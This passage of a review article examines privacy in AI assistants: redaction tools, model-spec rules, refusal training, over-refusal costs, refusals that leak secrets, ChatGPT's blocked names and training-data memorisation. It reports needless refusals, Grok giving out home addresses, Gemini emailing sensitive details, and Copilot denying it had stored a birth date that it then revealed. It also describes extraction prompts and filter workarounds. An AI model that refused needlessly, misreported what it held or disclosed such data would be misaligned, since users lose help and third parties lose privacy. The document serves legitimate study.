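- answering simple requests with a small model on the user's machine
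- replacing detected items with labels and restoring them later
- rephrasing the prompt with a local model
- swapping some words at random for similar ones
- running the remote model in protected hardware that its operator normally can't inspect
- running the model's first layers locally and sending only the resulting numbers
- computing on encrypted text
- dividing the data among several servers, none of which can read it alone

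The team tested the first four, which are practical now, on 1,300 synthetic prompts. It mostly simulated the others, so their results are weak evidence of how they would work in use. The table shows the percentage of sensitive items that still left the user's machine, whole or in part.

| Technique | Personal data | Passwords and settings | Indirect clues | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, using patterns only | 81.2 | 52.1 | 100 | 90.5 |
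| Labels, with name recognition | 15.3 | 31.8 | 95.0 | 58.5 |
| Labels and random word swaps | 17.6 | 30.3 | 95.0 | 51.7 |
| Labels and rephrasing | 13.9 | 31.6 | 94.1 | 55.8 |
| Local model where possible | 6.3 | 24.2 | 46.8 | 59.9 |
| Local model and labels | 1.2 | 6.3 | 44.5 | 38.1 |
| Local model, labels and rephrasing | 0.6 | 6.4 | 43.6 | 31.3 |

The best result for personal data, 0.6%, is due more to the local model than to redaction, because 94% of those prompts stayed on the machine. A three-billion-parameter model would have to answer them, and the team didn't measure how much worse its answers would be.

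The paper measured how much replacing sensitive details with labels reduced answer quality. A small Qwen model answered both the original and the labelled version of each prompt, and a judging model chose the better answer. The judge preferred the answer to the original prompt in 78% of 50 cases with personal data and 80% of 50 cases with passwords and settings. When a small Llama model judged 20 of the personal-data cases, it preferred the answer to the original prompt in 75%.

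With samples this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 65% to 87% for the 78% result, and from 53% to 89% for the 75% result. A preference also doesn't show how much better an answer was. Agyemang and colleagues don't mention restoring the labels before judging, so the judge may have marked some answers down for labels that the user would never have seen.

### Choosing what to keep, remove or replace

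A better redactor would treat details differently depending on the request. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) sorted 384 prompts, each containing five sensitive statements, by what the user wanted. They removed one statement at a time, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each shortened prompt, and used another model to score the change in answer quality. The scores have no natural unit, but their signs and relative sizes are informative.

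Removing details about family, friends or colleagues lowered answer quality the most when the user wanted a specific task done, by 14.25 points. Removing health details lowered it by 5.78 points when the user wanted support or conversation, but made almost no difference to requests for analysis. Removing financial details from factual questions slightly improved the answers, by 0.56 points.

When the user wanted a task done, removing a health detail scored 14.04 points better than replacing it with an invented one, because the model treated the invented condition as true. In supportive conversations, replacement scored 1.64 points better, because an invented illness still prompts the model to respond sympathetically.

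The largest figures may depend on very few prompts. Health details made up 3% of the statements in the full collection of 9,757 prompts, and about 18% of the prompts were task requests. If the 384 prompts had the same mix, only about ten statements were health details in task requests.

Liu and colleagues used these findings to train Veilmind, a small local model that keeps, removes or replaces each statement and later adds the missing details back to the answer. It has two modes, one favouring privacy and the other quality. Using 200 prompts, they compared Veilmind with Papillon, in which a local model writes a new prompt for the remote model, and PUFT, which is designed to keep only the details a task needs.

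| Method | Answers at least as good as the original | Sensitive statements still sent |
|---|---|---|
| Papillon, tuned version | 24.0% | 32.3% |
| PUFT, adapting to the request | 48.0% | 42.4% |
| PUFT, with a fixed list | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Veilmind, privacy mode | 66.0% | 40.5% |
| Veilmind, quality mode | 87.0% | 72.8% |

The privacy mode beats both versions of PUFT on both measures. The quality mode scores highly partly because it sends nearly three quarters of the sensitive statements. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was both the teacher model for Veilmind and the judge of the results, which may have favoured Veilmind.

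One of the published examples suggests that the judge was also lenient. A user asks for the most scenic drive from Belgrade to Rome, and Veilmind changes this to a trip from a city in the Balkans to a city in Italy. The remote model recommends an overnight ferry from Dubrovnik to Bari. The judge gave full marks to the restored answer, which puts the real cities back but describes the whole route as "by car" and doesn't mention the ferry.

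*PII-Bench* (2025) used GPT-4o and 200 descriptions of users to test plain masking of every detail, which none of these comparisons includes. Masking all personal data gave a quality score of 0.52 out of 1. Masking only the details unrelated to the question raised the score to 0.89 but lowered the share of personal data protected from 100% to 83%. Much of the quality lost by masking everything therefore came from masking a small share of the details.

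### Medical and support text

Redaction causes a moderate loss on medical questions. All five models that Deußer and colleagues tested lost three to seven percentage points on MedQA, a set of exam-style questions. Masking words by mistake can be more serious in real clinical notes. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), doctors reviewed words that de-identification software had wrongly removed. When a removal affected clinically relevant information, they usually judged the impact to be high.

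*RAGAL* (2026) reports that masking improved the answers of a government agency's technical support assistant. The assistant answers new questions by consulting old tickets, and it had been copying earlier users' details into its replies. After the developers replaced usernames, project codes and tax numbers with labels, the assistant wrote templates that the reader could fill in. The old values were irrelevant to the new questions, so removing them took nothing useful out of the answers.

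In broader tests, the loss also depended on the task. Software tested in *Tau-Eval* (2025) could still tell whether an anonymised review was positive, but did much worse at medical inference and at detecting fake news. *Redakto* (2026) reports no substantial loss of usefulness in most cases, even after accounting for how much personal data a text contained.

### Redacting the prompt or the finished answer

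In Ruth's case, a model that receives the full prompt can take her age into account when it tells Tom how urgent the problem is. If a filter then masks the names and ages in the answer, the advice is still right for a woman of 71. Masking her age in the prompt could change the advice, and restoring her age afterwards wouldn't undo that change.

Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, compared the two approaches on 800 news articles, Enron e-mails and court cases. GPT-4o mini summarised each document, and the team redacted either the document beforehand or the summary afterwards. They then compared each result with the unredacted summary, on scales where 1 means identical. These are the scores with labels:

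| Texts | Shared wording: document redacted | Summary redacted | Similar meaning: document redacted | Summary redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| E-mails | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Court cases | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Comparing the two methods on shared wording unfairly favours redacting the summary, which scores far higher. A redacted summary is the original with some words masked, so most of its wording has to match, whereas a summary of a redacted document is a new text that could be just as good in different words. The gap in similarity of meaning is small, and it reverses for news. Summarising may need names less than other tasks do, so redacting the answer could have a larger advantage for a question like the one about Ruth.

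Redacting answers often protected people less than redacting news articles. When the team deleted personal data, an automated leakage score from 0 to 100 was 23 for redacted answers and 8 for redacted articles. When the team labelled the data instead, the results were mixed.

Redacting an answer doesn't always preserve more of it than refusing would. If the user had asked only for Ruth's age, masking it would leave no answer.

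## When do models refuse, and what do refusals cost and reveal?

A model asked only for Ruth's age has to give it or decline. Under the rules developers publish for this decision, a flat refusal is often the wrong response. It can deny people help they were entitled to, and it can also reveal the information it was meant to protect.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Protect people's privacy" alongside obeying the law among the rules in the first draft, from May 2024. The October version gives examples of how the privacy rule applies (OpenAI, 2025). The model must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. For public figures, it should give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.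 Neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can switch the rule off.

| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The phone number and e-mail address of Toronto's mayor | Give the details of the mayor's office |
| The mayor's personal mobile number | Decline, and offer the office's details |
| A list of estate agents in Plano, Texas | Give names and contact details |
| Home addresses, Social Security numbers and card details of everyone at a company called Acme | Decline to give these, and suggest another way to approach the company |
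| A spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers from an alumni directory that the user uploaded | Make the spreadsheet |

For four of these five requests, all except the one for the mayor's mobile number, OpenAI also wrote a flat refusal and marked it as a violation. Even the person who wants Acme's card details should get some help, since their stated aim was a business partnership.

The alumni directory falls under an exception for text that users supply themselves. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the phone numbers and that many other tools could rearrange them. The model can translate, summarise or reformat the text, but it can't add missing details or follow a link to fetch more. It should assume that the user has a right to the file. The model can't tell a stolen directory from any other, so OpenAI leaves such misuse to measures outside the model, such as monitoring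 for unusual activity.

OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure built on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the latest version similar in practice to the previous one, though the rules that nobody can override now put more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. Under new pages on memory, a model should use what it remembers about its user to adapt its answers, preferably without drawing attention to this knowledge, and should not give away private details. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that, by OpenAI's own account, current models don't yet fully follow the document.

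The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment. Claude has to weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance against other values, such as access to information. Businesses can restrict what Claude does for their customers, but they can't make it help collect those customers' data illegally. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't tell them why.

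Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best way to respond to all of them. Suppose 990 of them want a private person's home address to return a parcel or send a card, and ten want to frighten her. Most of the 990 can ask her or a friend for the address, while a visit from one of the ten could be terrible, so declining seems right. If the request were for the phone number of the mayor's office, the ten could do little harm with it.

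The two approaches differ most when someone has an unusual but good reason for asking. OpenAI's October 2025 version explicitly had no "good cause" exception for sensitive personal data, so a worried sister couldn't get an address by explaining why she needed it, and neither could a former husband pretending to be a worried brother. A model that used its judgment could help the sister, but it would risk giving the address to the former husband too.

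### How models learn to refuse

A model trained only to predict text from the web does not refuse consistently. Developers usually train it to do so in two stages. First they train it on requests paired with good replies, some of which are refusals. Then they use reinforcement learning, often with another model grading the replies. Anthropic has also had models criticise and revise their own answers against written principles. OpenAI trains its reasoning models on the text of its safety rules so they can reason through the rules before answering.

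For years, this training taught models to decide whether to refuse mainly by judging the request. They learned to apologize and refuse if it looked harmful, and to comply fully otherwise. That works badly for privacy, because an innocent request for an address can be worded exactly like a dangerous one.

In August 2025, with the release of GPT-5, OpenAI described a different method called "safe completions", which scores what the answer contains. In simplified form, the score is:

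reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors range from 0 to 1. An answer can score as helpful by doing what the user asked or by serving the purpose of the request in another way. Suppose a user wants a former colleague's home address to return some books. The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the address | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
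| Gives the street without the house number | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Declines, and drafts a message that a mutual friend could pass on | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the two numbers stops helpfulness from making up for a dangerous answer. If the grader added them, giving the full address would score 1.0 and the flat refusal 1.1, which is nearly the same. With multiplication, the address scores zero, and the flat refusal scores far less than the draft message.

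The Model Spec's wording changed in the same period. In April 2025, it referred to categories that require "refusal or extra caution" (OpenAI, 2025), and by October the phrase was "refusal or safe completion".

The method still depends on a grader that can recognise a privacy violation, and an alternative can also disclose personal information. If the model suggests leaving the books at the clinic where the colleague now works, it keeps her home address private but discloses her employer. If she is hiding from the person asking, that could be just as dangerous.

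### What happens when people ask

In December 2025, the news site Futurism tested xAI's chatbot Grok by entering the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, each followed by the word "address". Grok gave ten current home addresses, seven former ones and four workplaces. It flatly declined only once. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused similar requests on privacy grounds.

Ten out of 33 is 30%, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 47%, and the names weren't a random selection of the public. Grok had probably found most of the addresses on sites that sell or publish such records. The best argument for answering is that a determined stalker could have searched those sites too. But an assistant removes most of the effort, and that effort is much of what keeps an ordinary person hard to find. The seven outdated addresses also pose a risk, because other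 people presumably live there now.

Assistants also have to decide what to tell a user about that user. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested this on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people whose details covered 83 kinds of personal information, and revealed those details to each assistant during ordinary chats. In some chats, they pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this".

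They then tried to get each detail back with three kinds of pressure. The first kind of prompt set a task that needed the detail. The second demanded that the assistant complete a sentence about it within 60 seconds. The third described an urgent situation and claimed that the person asking owned the data or had permission to receive it. A judging model counted a response as safe if it held back the detail but gave the user some useful guidance. ChatGPT did this 47.4% of the time, Claude 44.4% and Replika 16.6%.

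Outright refusals on grounds of privacy, safety or policy were less common. Gemini gave them in 27.5% of cases and Replika in 2.5%. They were most common for identifiers such as passport and card numbers, at 31.3%, and rare for preferences, at 4.8%. The preferences included favourite foods and hobbies, for which few refusals seem sensible, but also sexual preferences, which European law protects more strictly than card numbers. The models seem to have learned much the same list of sensitive items that a simple filter uses.

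A separate experiment with Gemini had a similar result. Gemini was the only one of the five models that would send e-mails without further help, and its messages to an outside recipient disclosed a remembered detail in 31.9% of attempts. It mostly withheld identifiers, but it revealed that one of the invented people had come out as gay and lost contact with their family, and that one had needed emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Models generally refuse less when they work through tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found this for harmful requests with all eight open models it tested.

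The totals in FORGETMENOT need careful interpretation, because an assistant can't disclose what it never stored. The table covers accounts that had only ordinary chats, after the researchers deleted the chat history but left the saved memory in place. The last column counts every response that withheld the detail, whether or not it offered guidance. Replika's storage figure is calculated from the published average.

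| Assistant | Details stored | Details not disclosed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Replika | about 59% | 56.5% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 73.4% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 86.6% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 87.3% |

The three assistants that stored the least also disclosed the least. They probably withheld some information only because they hadn't stored it, so storing less personal data may protect users better than training a model not to disclose it. In the accounts from which Jarin and colleagues had deleted everything, non-disclosure rose to 85.8%, but they warn against reading this as an increase in refusals.

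It is also debatable whether withholding the details was right, since they belonged to the account holder and the prompts came from that person's own account. Refusing helps if somebody else has got into the account or a malicious web page has planted the prompt. But it only hinders a user who has forgotten an insurance number and is in a hurry.

### Needless refusals and who pays for them

Models have long over-refused privacy questions. XSTest, a 2023 set of 250 harmless questions, includes some about public facts about real people and some about the private lives of fictional characters, who have no privacy to protect. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard safety instructions, fully refused 38% of the whole set. Newer models do much better on such easy questions. OpenAI warns its models against subtler mistakes, such as treating an estate agent's business number as secret because the agent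 is a private individual.

FORGETMENOT's results suggest that about 23% of ChatGPT's responses, 43% of Claude's and 46% of Replika's withheld a personal detail and gave no useful guidance. These rough estimates come from subtracting the safe responses from all the responses that withheld a detail, and they assume that the paper's averages all cover the same tests. The prompts were deliberately pushy, so a polite user might fare better.

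A needless refusal first harms the person asking. A resident can't reach the mayor's office, and the volunteer who runs an alumni association has to type out hundreds of phone numbers. People with less time or skill suffer more because they are less able to find the information elsewhere. Refusals also harm people who never see them. An estate agent misses a client, and a patient waits while a doctor rings the ward for information that could have been in the letter.

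Refusing can harm the privacy of the person it is meant to protect. Users can delete a memory only if they know it exists. In FORGETMENOT, asking about details one by one revealed more than the assistants' own memory pages did, by an average of 21.2 percentage points after ordinary chats. An assistant that declines to tell its user what it has stored makes that gap harder to notice. Deletion was also unreliable. ChatGPT still answered 26.7% of direct questions correctly 48 hours after the researchers deleted all chats and memories from the account.

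Disclosing personal data by mistake can still do more harm than refusing needlessly. Someone who gets a needless refusal can usually ask again or look elsewhere, but nobody can take back a home address once a stalker has it. That justifies some over-refusal for home addresses, but none for the address of the mayor's office.

### How a refusal can confirm a secret

Suppose a clinic's assistant refuses to discuss its patients but answers questions about anyone else with "I have no record of that person". A refusal to discuss a neighbour then reveals that the neighbour is a patient. The person asking can check this by asking about an invented name and comparing the replies.

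The refusal is informative even if the assistant is inconsistent. Suppose that 1% of the town attends the clinic, and that the assistant refuses to discuss every patient and, by mistake, 2% of other people. After a refusal, the probability that the neighbour is a patient is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 34%

The refusal raises the probability that the person is a patient from 1% to 34%, even though it discloses none of the record. The probability would stay at 1% only if the reply were equally likely for patients and non-patients.

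When a user makes a series of guesses, refusing to answer only the sensitive ones can reveal more, much as masking only the sensitive diagnoses does. If the assistant says a patient doesn't have asthma or diabetes but refuses to discuss HIV, the refusal effectively confirms HIV. The wording of a single refusal can also be enough, since "I can't share her psychiatric records" reveals that she has some.

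Freedom-of-information law has dealt with this problem for decades. In 1975, the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its attempts to stop the press from reporting on the Glomar Explorer, a ship it had used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny having any, and American lawyers still call this a "Glomar response". Agencies also use it to protect individuals. If someone requests the FBI's file on a neighbour, refusing to release it would reveal that the FBI had investigated the neighbour. British law also lets public bodies neither confirm nor deny that they hold information about a person if confirming it would break data protection rules.

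The reply only works if the agency also gives it when there is no file. An agency that answers "no records" whenever it can, and saves "neither confirm nor deny" for the other cases, is in the same position as the clinic. The assistant should therefore choose its reply from the question and the identity of the person asking, before anything searches the records. For example, it could give every outsider who asks about a named person the same answer:

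> I can't tell you whether anyone is a patient here. If you are asking about yourself, sign in to see your records.

This is harder to arrange in a model than in a government office, because a model that can see the record may word its refusal slightly differently from one that can't. Keeping the record from the model until the person has signed in solves that problem and also prevents a longer delay from revealing that a record exists.

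Refusing everyone means that people with harmless questions learn nothing, even if the honest answer is that no record exists. Telling everyone "I have no record" would hide just as much, but it would be a lie whenever a record did exist. Copilot has already done something similar, though perhaps not on purpose. It told Jarin and colleagues that it hadn't stored the user's date of birth, then gave the date in response to a different prompt.

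Telling users about a redaction can also reveal what was redacted. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, if local law requires a model to leave out something that OpenAI's own rules would allow, the model must tell the user what type of information it removed and why. Suppose a country bans publishing old criminal convictions. An answer about a local builder that ends with "I have left out information about convictions" follows the rule but reveals that the builder has an old conviction. The assistant could avoid this by telling every user in that country that it never reports old convictions, whoever the question is about.

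### When the leftover scores point to the answer

*TUPLE-Bench* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied "typed decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and report a score for each. Companies use the scores to decide, for example, whether a person should check the result. The secrets in the test were the causes of faults and delays, not personal data, but the same thing could happen with a diagnosis.

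In one case, a worker handling complaints may learn that a parcel is late but not whether the reason was a missed transfer or a backlog at the sorting centre. The researchers gave each model the private evidence, a list of 16 possible causes and a further option called "withhold", and told it to withhold the cause. An invented response might look like this:

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Withhold | 0.90 |
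| Missed transfer | 0.07 |
| Sorting backlog | 0.01 |
| The other 14 causes together | 0.02 |

The model has obeyed the instruction, but anyone who ignores the first row can see which cause it considers most likely.

Nine models each produced 1,440 responses. Three of them, Sage, Mercury Decide and OpenJev, revealed the cause almost every time. Sage withheld an answer in 98.96% of cases, but its top remaining score identified the cause in 98.25% of those. Mercury Decide withheld almost as often, and its remaining scores were right 99.50% of the time. OpenJev never withheld an answer and named the correct cause in 96.94% of its responses. Counting only refusals would make Sage and Mercury Decide look safe and OpenJev look useless.

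That test makes leaks easy because the secret causes are among the options. In a second test, Yang and colleagues listed only the broad categories that the worker was allowed to know, such as "delay" or "damage". They then trained software to guess which of two possible causes lay behind each response, so random guessing would be right half the time. Depending on the model, the software was right in 51% to 58% of cases when given only the chosen category, and in 63% to 75% when given the model's scores for all the categories. The private evidence had evidently affected how confident the models were, even when they chose the same category.

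Removing the scores would fix most of this, but they are useful. In all 27 comparisons, each covering one model and one task, having the scores reduced the cost of later decisions by 10% to 76%. In a proposed compromise, software replaces each set of scores with a standard set that would lead to the same decisions. This reduces the leak but doesn't end it, because the decisions themselves can depend on the secret.

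People who use a chatbot through its ordinary web page don't see scores like these. But some developer services can return the probabilities of the words a model considered, and those might contain similar traces when the model refuses. A company that exposes these probabilities should test them separately from the text.

### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It began an answer normally, stopped when it reached the name, and showed a message saying it couldn't produce a response. People tried riddles, codes and spelling the name backwards, mostly without success. They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

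The sudden stop suggested that software outside the model was checking the words as they appeared. A model trained to refuse would normally have declined at the start and in its own words. OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and the name soon worked again. The company didn't give a similar explanation for the other names, which stayed blocked longer.

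Several of the blocked names belonged to people with a known grievance. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT generated a false statement that he had gone to prison for bribery, which he had in fact helped to expose. ChatGPT had also generated a fictitious sexual harassment allegation against Turley, an American law professor. Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, said he had asked OpenAI to stop processing his data. The blocks were presumably a quick way to prevent more false statements or to comply with requests like Scorza's.

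The blocks also drew attention to the people on the list. Before they became news, few ChatGPT users would have known that Hood or Scorza had any quarrel with OpenAI. Afterwards, anyone could test a name and guess from the error message that its owner had complained. Such guesses are unreliable, as David Mayer's case shows. People online linked the name to a member of the Rothschild family, who denied any connection to the block.

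Blocking a name also affected everyone else who had it, so blocks on common names affected more people. A student called David Faber couldn't get help with a CV that had his name at the top, and a teacher couldn't have ChatGPT sort a class list that included him. Neither had complained, and neither had an obvious way to get the block removed.

People could also use a blocked name to disrupt ChatGPT on purpose. Riley Goodside, known for finding flaws in language models, put "David Mayer" in faint type in an image and showed that this could halt a conversation. A website owner could similarly hide a blocked name on a page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

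### Blocking a name or blocking a claim

OpenAI could have tried to block the false statement about Hood without blocking his name. The table compares what each kind of block would do if it worked as intended.

| Request | Name blocked | False claim blocked |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is Brian Hood, the Australian mayor?" | Stops | Answers, without the prison sentence |
| "Did Brian Hood go to prison for bribery?" | Stops | Corrects the mistake or declines |
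| "Write a reference for Brian Hood, my plumber" | Stops | Answers |
| "Who helped to expose the bribery?" | Stops on reaching his name | Answers |

Blocking the claim is clearly better for users, for Hood's namesakes and for Hood, who may well want people to know what he did. It is also much harder, because a claim can be worded in any number of ways, whereas simple software can match a fixed string like a name in microseconds. "He served time over the banknote affair" repeats the falsehood without the words "prison" or "bribery". A filter that looks for Hood's name near the word "bribery" would catch many false versions, but it would also block the true story. A language model could judge the meaning of each sentence, but like any blocking filter it would miss some false claims and block some true ones.

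A model that invented one crime for Hood could invent another that nobody has reported yet, and only a block on his name would stop both. A name block is therefore defensible as an emergency measure for a few days while the developer works on something narrower. Both kinds of block require the company to keep a list of people, which may concern regulators, and neither removes anything from the model.

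A model can often correct a false claim instead of refusing. The developer can give it a reliable account of the case whenever Brian Hood's name comes up, so that it answers "No, he reported the bribery". Refusing would be worse for Hood, because "I can't discuss whether Brian Hood went to prison" sounds like a confirmation. If a claim is true but private, denying it would be a lie and giving an accurate account would disclose the facts, so the model needs to give the same reply it would give about anyone.

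## Can filters stop a model from repeating memorised personal data?

Blocking Brian Hood's name did not remove anything ChatGPT's model had learned about him. No output filter changes what a model has learned, so a filter helps only if it recognises the data each time the model writes it. For memorised data, developers can also compare an answer with the training text it may have come from. This works fairly well for long passages copied word for word, but badly for phone numbers and home addresses, which are short and fit into any sentence.

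### What counts as memorisation

Training adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that it predicts the next token better. For some passages, this makes the model far more likely to produce the original wording than it would otherwise be. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) calls such a passage memorised, and uses "extraction" for the narrower case in which a prompt makes the model write the passage out.

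Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that OpenAI's GPT-2 could write out personal details of people in its training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text on a larger scale, including from models in commercial use.

The usual test gives a model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether it continues with the next 50. Some versions also accept small differences. The test measures what someone who already has part of the document could get from the model. Other tests use general prompts and search the answers for anything that appears in the training data, which is closer to ordinary use.

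Output that matches training data is weak evidence of memorisation, because a good model can complete a common phrase it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They gave it the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles created after that data ended. It correctly wrote the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

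Long matches are much better evidence of memorisation than short ones, which is a problem for privacy because a phone number is only a few tokens long. But predictability matters as well as length. A model has a one in ten million chance of guessing seven random digits on its first try, whereas firstname.surname@gmail.com is easy to guess from a person's name.

Some memorised text is also impractical to extract, because the model would need far too many attempts to produce it. By Cooper and colleagues' measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

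### Why some details stick

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested seven older open models whose training data included Enron e-mails. They collected 315,000 outputs and searched them for real e-mail addresses from those messages.

| Times the address appears in training | Addresses | Recovered at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
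| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

Each repetition of a string in the training data pushes the model's parameters further towards reproducing it. An address in an e-mail signature, for example, appears in every message its owner sends and in every reply that quotes those messages.

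Larger models can store more rare details. Makhlouf and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same data. With prompts that contained no real text, a model with 160 million parameters produced 6 real addresses in 5,000 outputs, and one with 1.4 billion produced 263.

Longer prompts also increase extraction, because they narrow down which document the model is continuing. Millions of phone numbers could follow "call me on", but probably only one follows the last 80 tokens of a particular web page. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded 483 e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and its copies were less accurate with shorter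 prompts. Most of the exact copies were e-mail or IP addresses, and the published percentages imply that the model got only six of 142 phone numbers right.

### Memory or guesswork

A longer prompt may also reveal the answer. If a web page names Maria Kowalska just before her e-mail address, a model can guess most of the address without having memorised it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in 32 languages by measuring how much of each address or number the prompt already contained.

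Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, correctly completed 1.08% of e-mail addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. When it succeeded, the prompt typically contained most of the answer. For instance, some phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only one or two digits. When the team counted only prompts with few such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated memorisation, which seems right for addresses built from names. Their explanation fits the phone numbers in Makhlouf and colleagues' study less well. Coworkers' numbers often share their first few digits, but nobody can work out a whole phone number from a name. The models in that study also recovered only 1.4% of the numbers that appeared once in training, compared with 26.3% of those that appeared at least 46 times.

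Luo and colleagues also asked their models for lists of contact details without naming anyone. The largest model produced 140 real e-mail addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, about 0.3% of what it generated, which the team considers negligible. Some of the addresses were generic, such as info@, and some of the numbers may have been guessed by chance. But even a low rate can affect many people if enough users ask.

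The owner of a phone number won't care whether the model remembered or guessed it. But a filter that compares answers with the training data will miss a correct guess if the number was never in that data.

### Books, code and people

Tests of more recent models have found plenty of memorised text but little personal data in it. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a test that prompted the model with 50-token openings from more than 700,000 training documents and checked whether its output matched the next 50 tokens. Google then ran a detector over the matching continuations and found no personal data. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also reports finding no personal data in the memorised output of Google's smaller open models, which produced about 24 times as many near copies as exact ones.

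These results are reassuring up to a point, but the test counts personal data only in continuations that match all or nearly all of the original text. It doesn't count a memorised phone number that the model puts in a new sentence. Newer models may also behave differently.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which studies books rather than personal data, reports that commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced near-verbatim book text.

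Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, examined how often models repeat training data when nobody is trying to extract it. They compared 200,000 outputs from three open models with the models' full training data and counted matches of at least 50 tokens. Prompts made of everyday sentences produced such a match in less than 1% of outputs, while prompts taken from the openings of training documents did so in 9.0% to 13.6%. With no prompt, OLMo 3 32B produced a match in 41.4% of outputs, mostly coding exercises and other code. The models had not yet been trained as assistants, and that training could raise or lower these rates.

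These models most often repeat text that many websites copy, such as software licences. Most people's phone numbers don't appear on many websites, but a press officer's might, and so might the number of someone whose details were in a widely copied data leak.

### How a filter recognises training text

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemFree, a filter that prevents a model from copying its training data exactly. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a ten-token string from the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

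Searching the whole training set at every step would be far too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, which is a long row of zeros and ones. To store a string, the software calculates several positions from it and sets each to one. To look up a string, it calculates the positions again. If any position holds a zero, the string was never stored, so the filter never misses a stored string. If all of them hold ones, the string was probably stored, but other strings may have set the same positions, so the filter occasionally stops a harmless string.

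The team reduced the index for an 800-gigabyte dataset from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6 by leaving out rare strings. In their tests, the index held only strings that appeared at least ten times, so it would leave out a number that appeared on a single web page. This may matter less than it seems, because 83% of the addresses that Makhlouf and colleagues recovered appeared at least 14 times.

The ten-token window is a bigger problem for personal data. Suppose a model has memorised a plumber's web page that reads "For bookings ring Dana Whitfield on 555 0142". If it later writes "Dana's number is 555 0142", it repeats the number without matching any ten-token string. A shorter window would catch the number but also block thousands of ordinary phrases.

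### Near copies

Ippolito and colleagues found that blocking exact copies wasn't enough, even for long passages. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked suggestions overlapping with public code by about 150 characters. When the existing code used French variable names, Copilot wrote a famous function with French names, and the filter let it through. In other cases, Copilot's output passed the filter because of a spelling mistake, a change of capitals or different spacing, though nobody had asked for these changes.

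MemFree had the same weakness. It made the outputs much less similar to the training text on average, but it sometimes changed only about one token in ten, and many of the remaining near copies were lists of numbers. In the plumber's case, the filter might make the model write "to book" instead of "for bookings" and leave the phone number intact. If the filter changed a digit instead, the answer would give customers a stranger's number.

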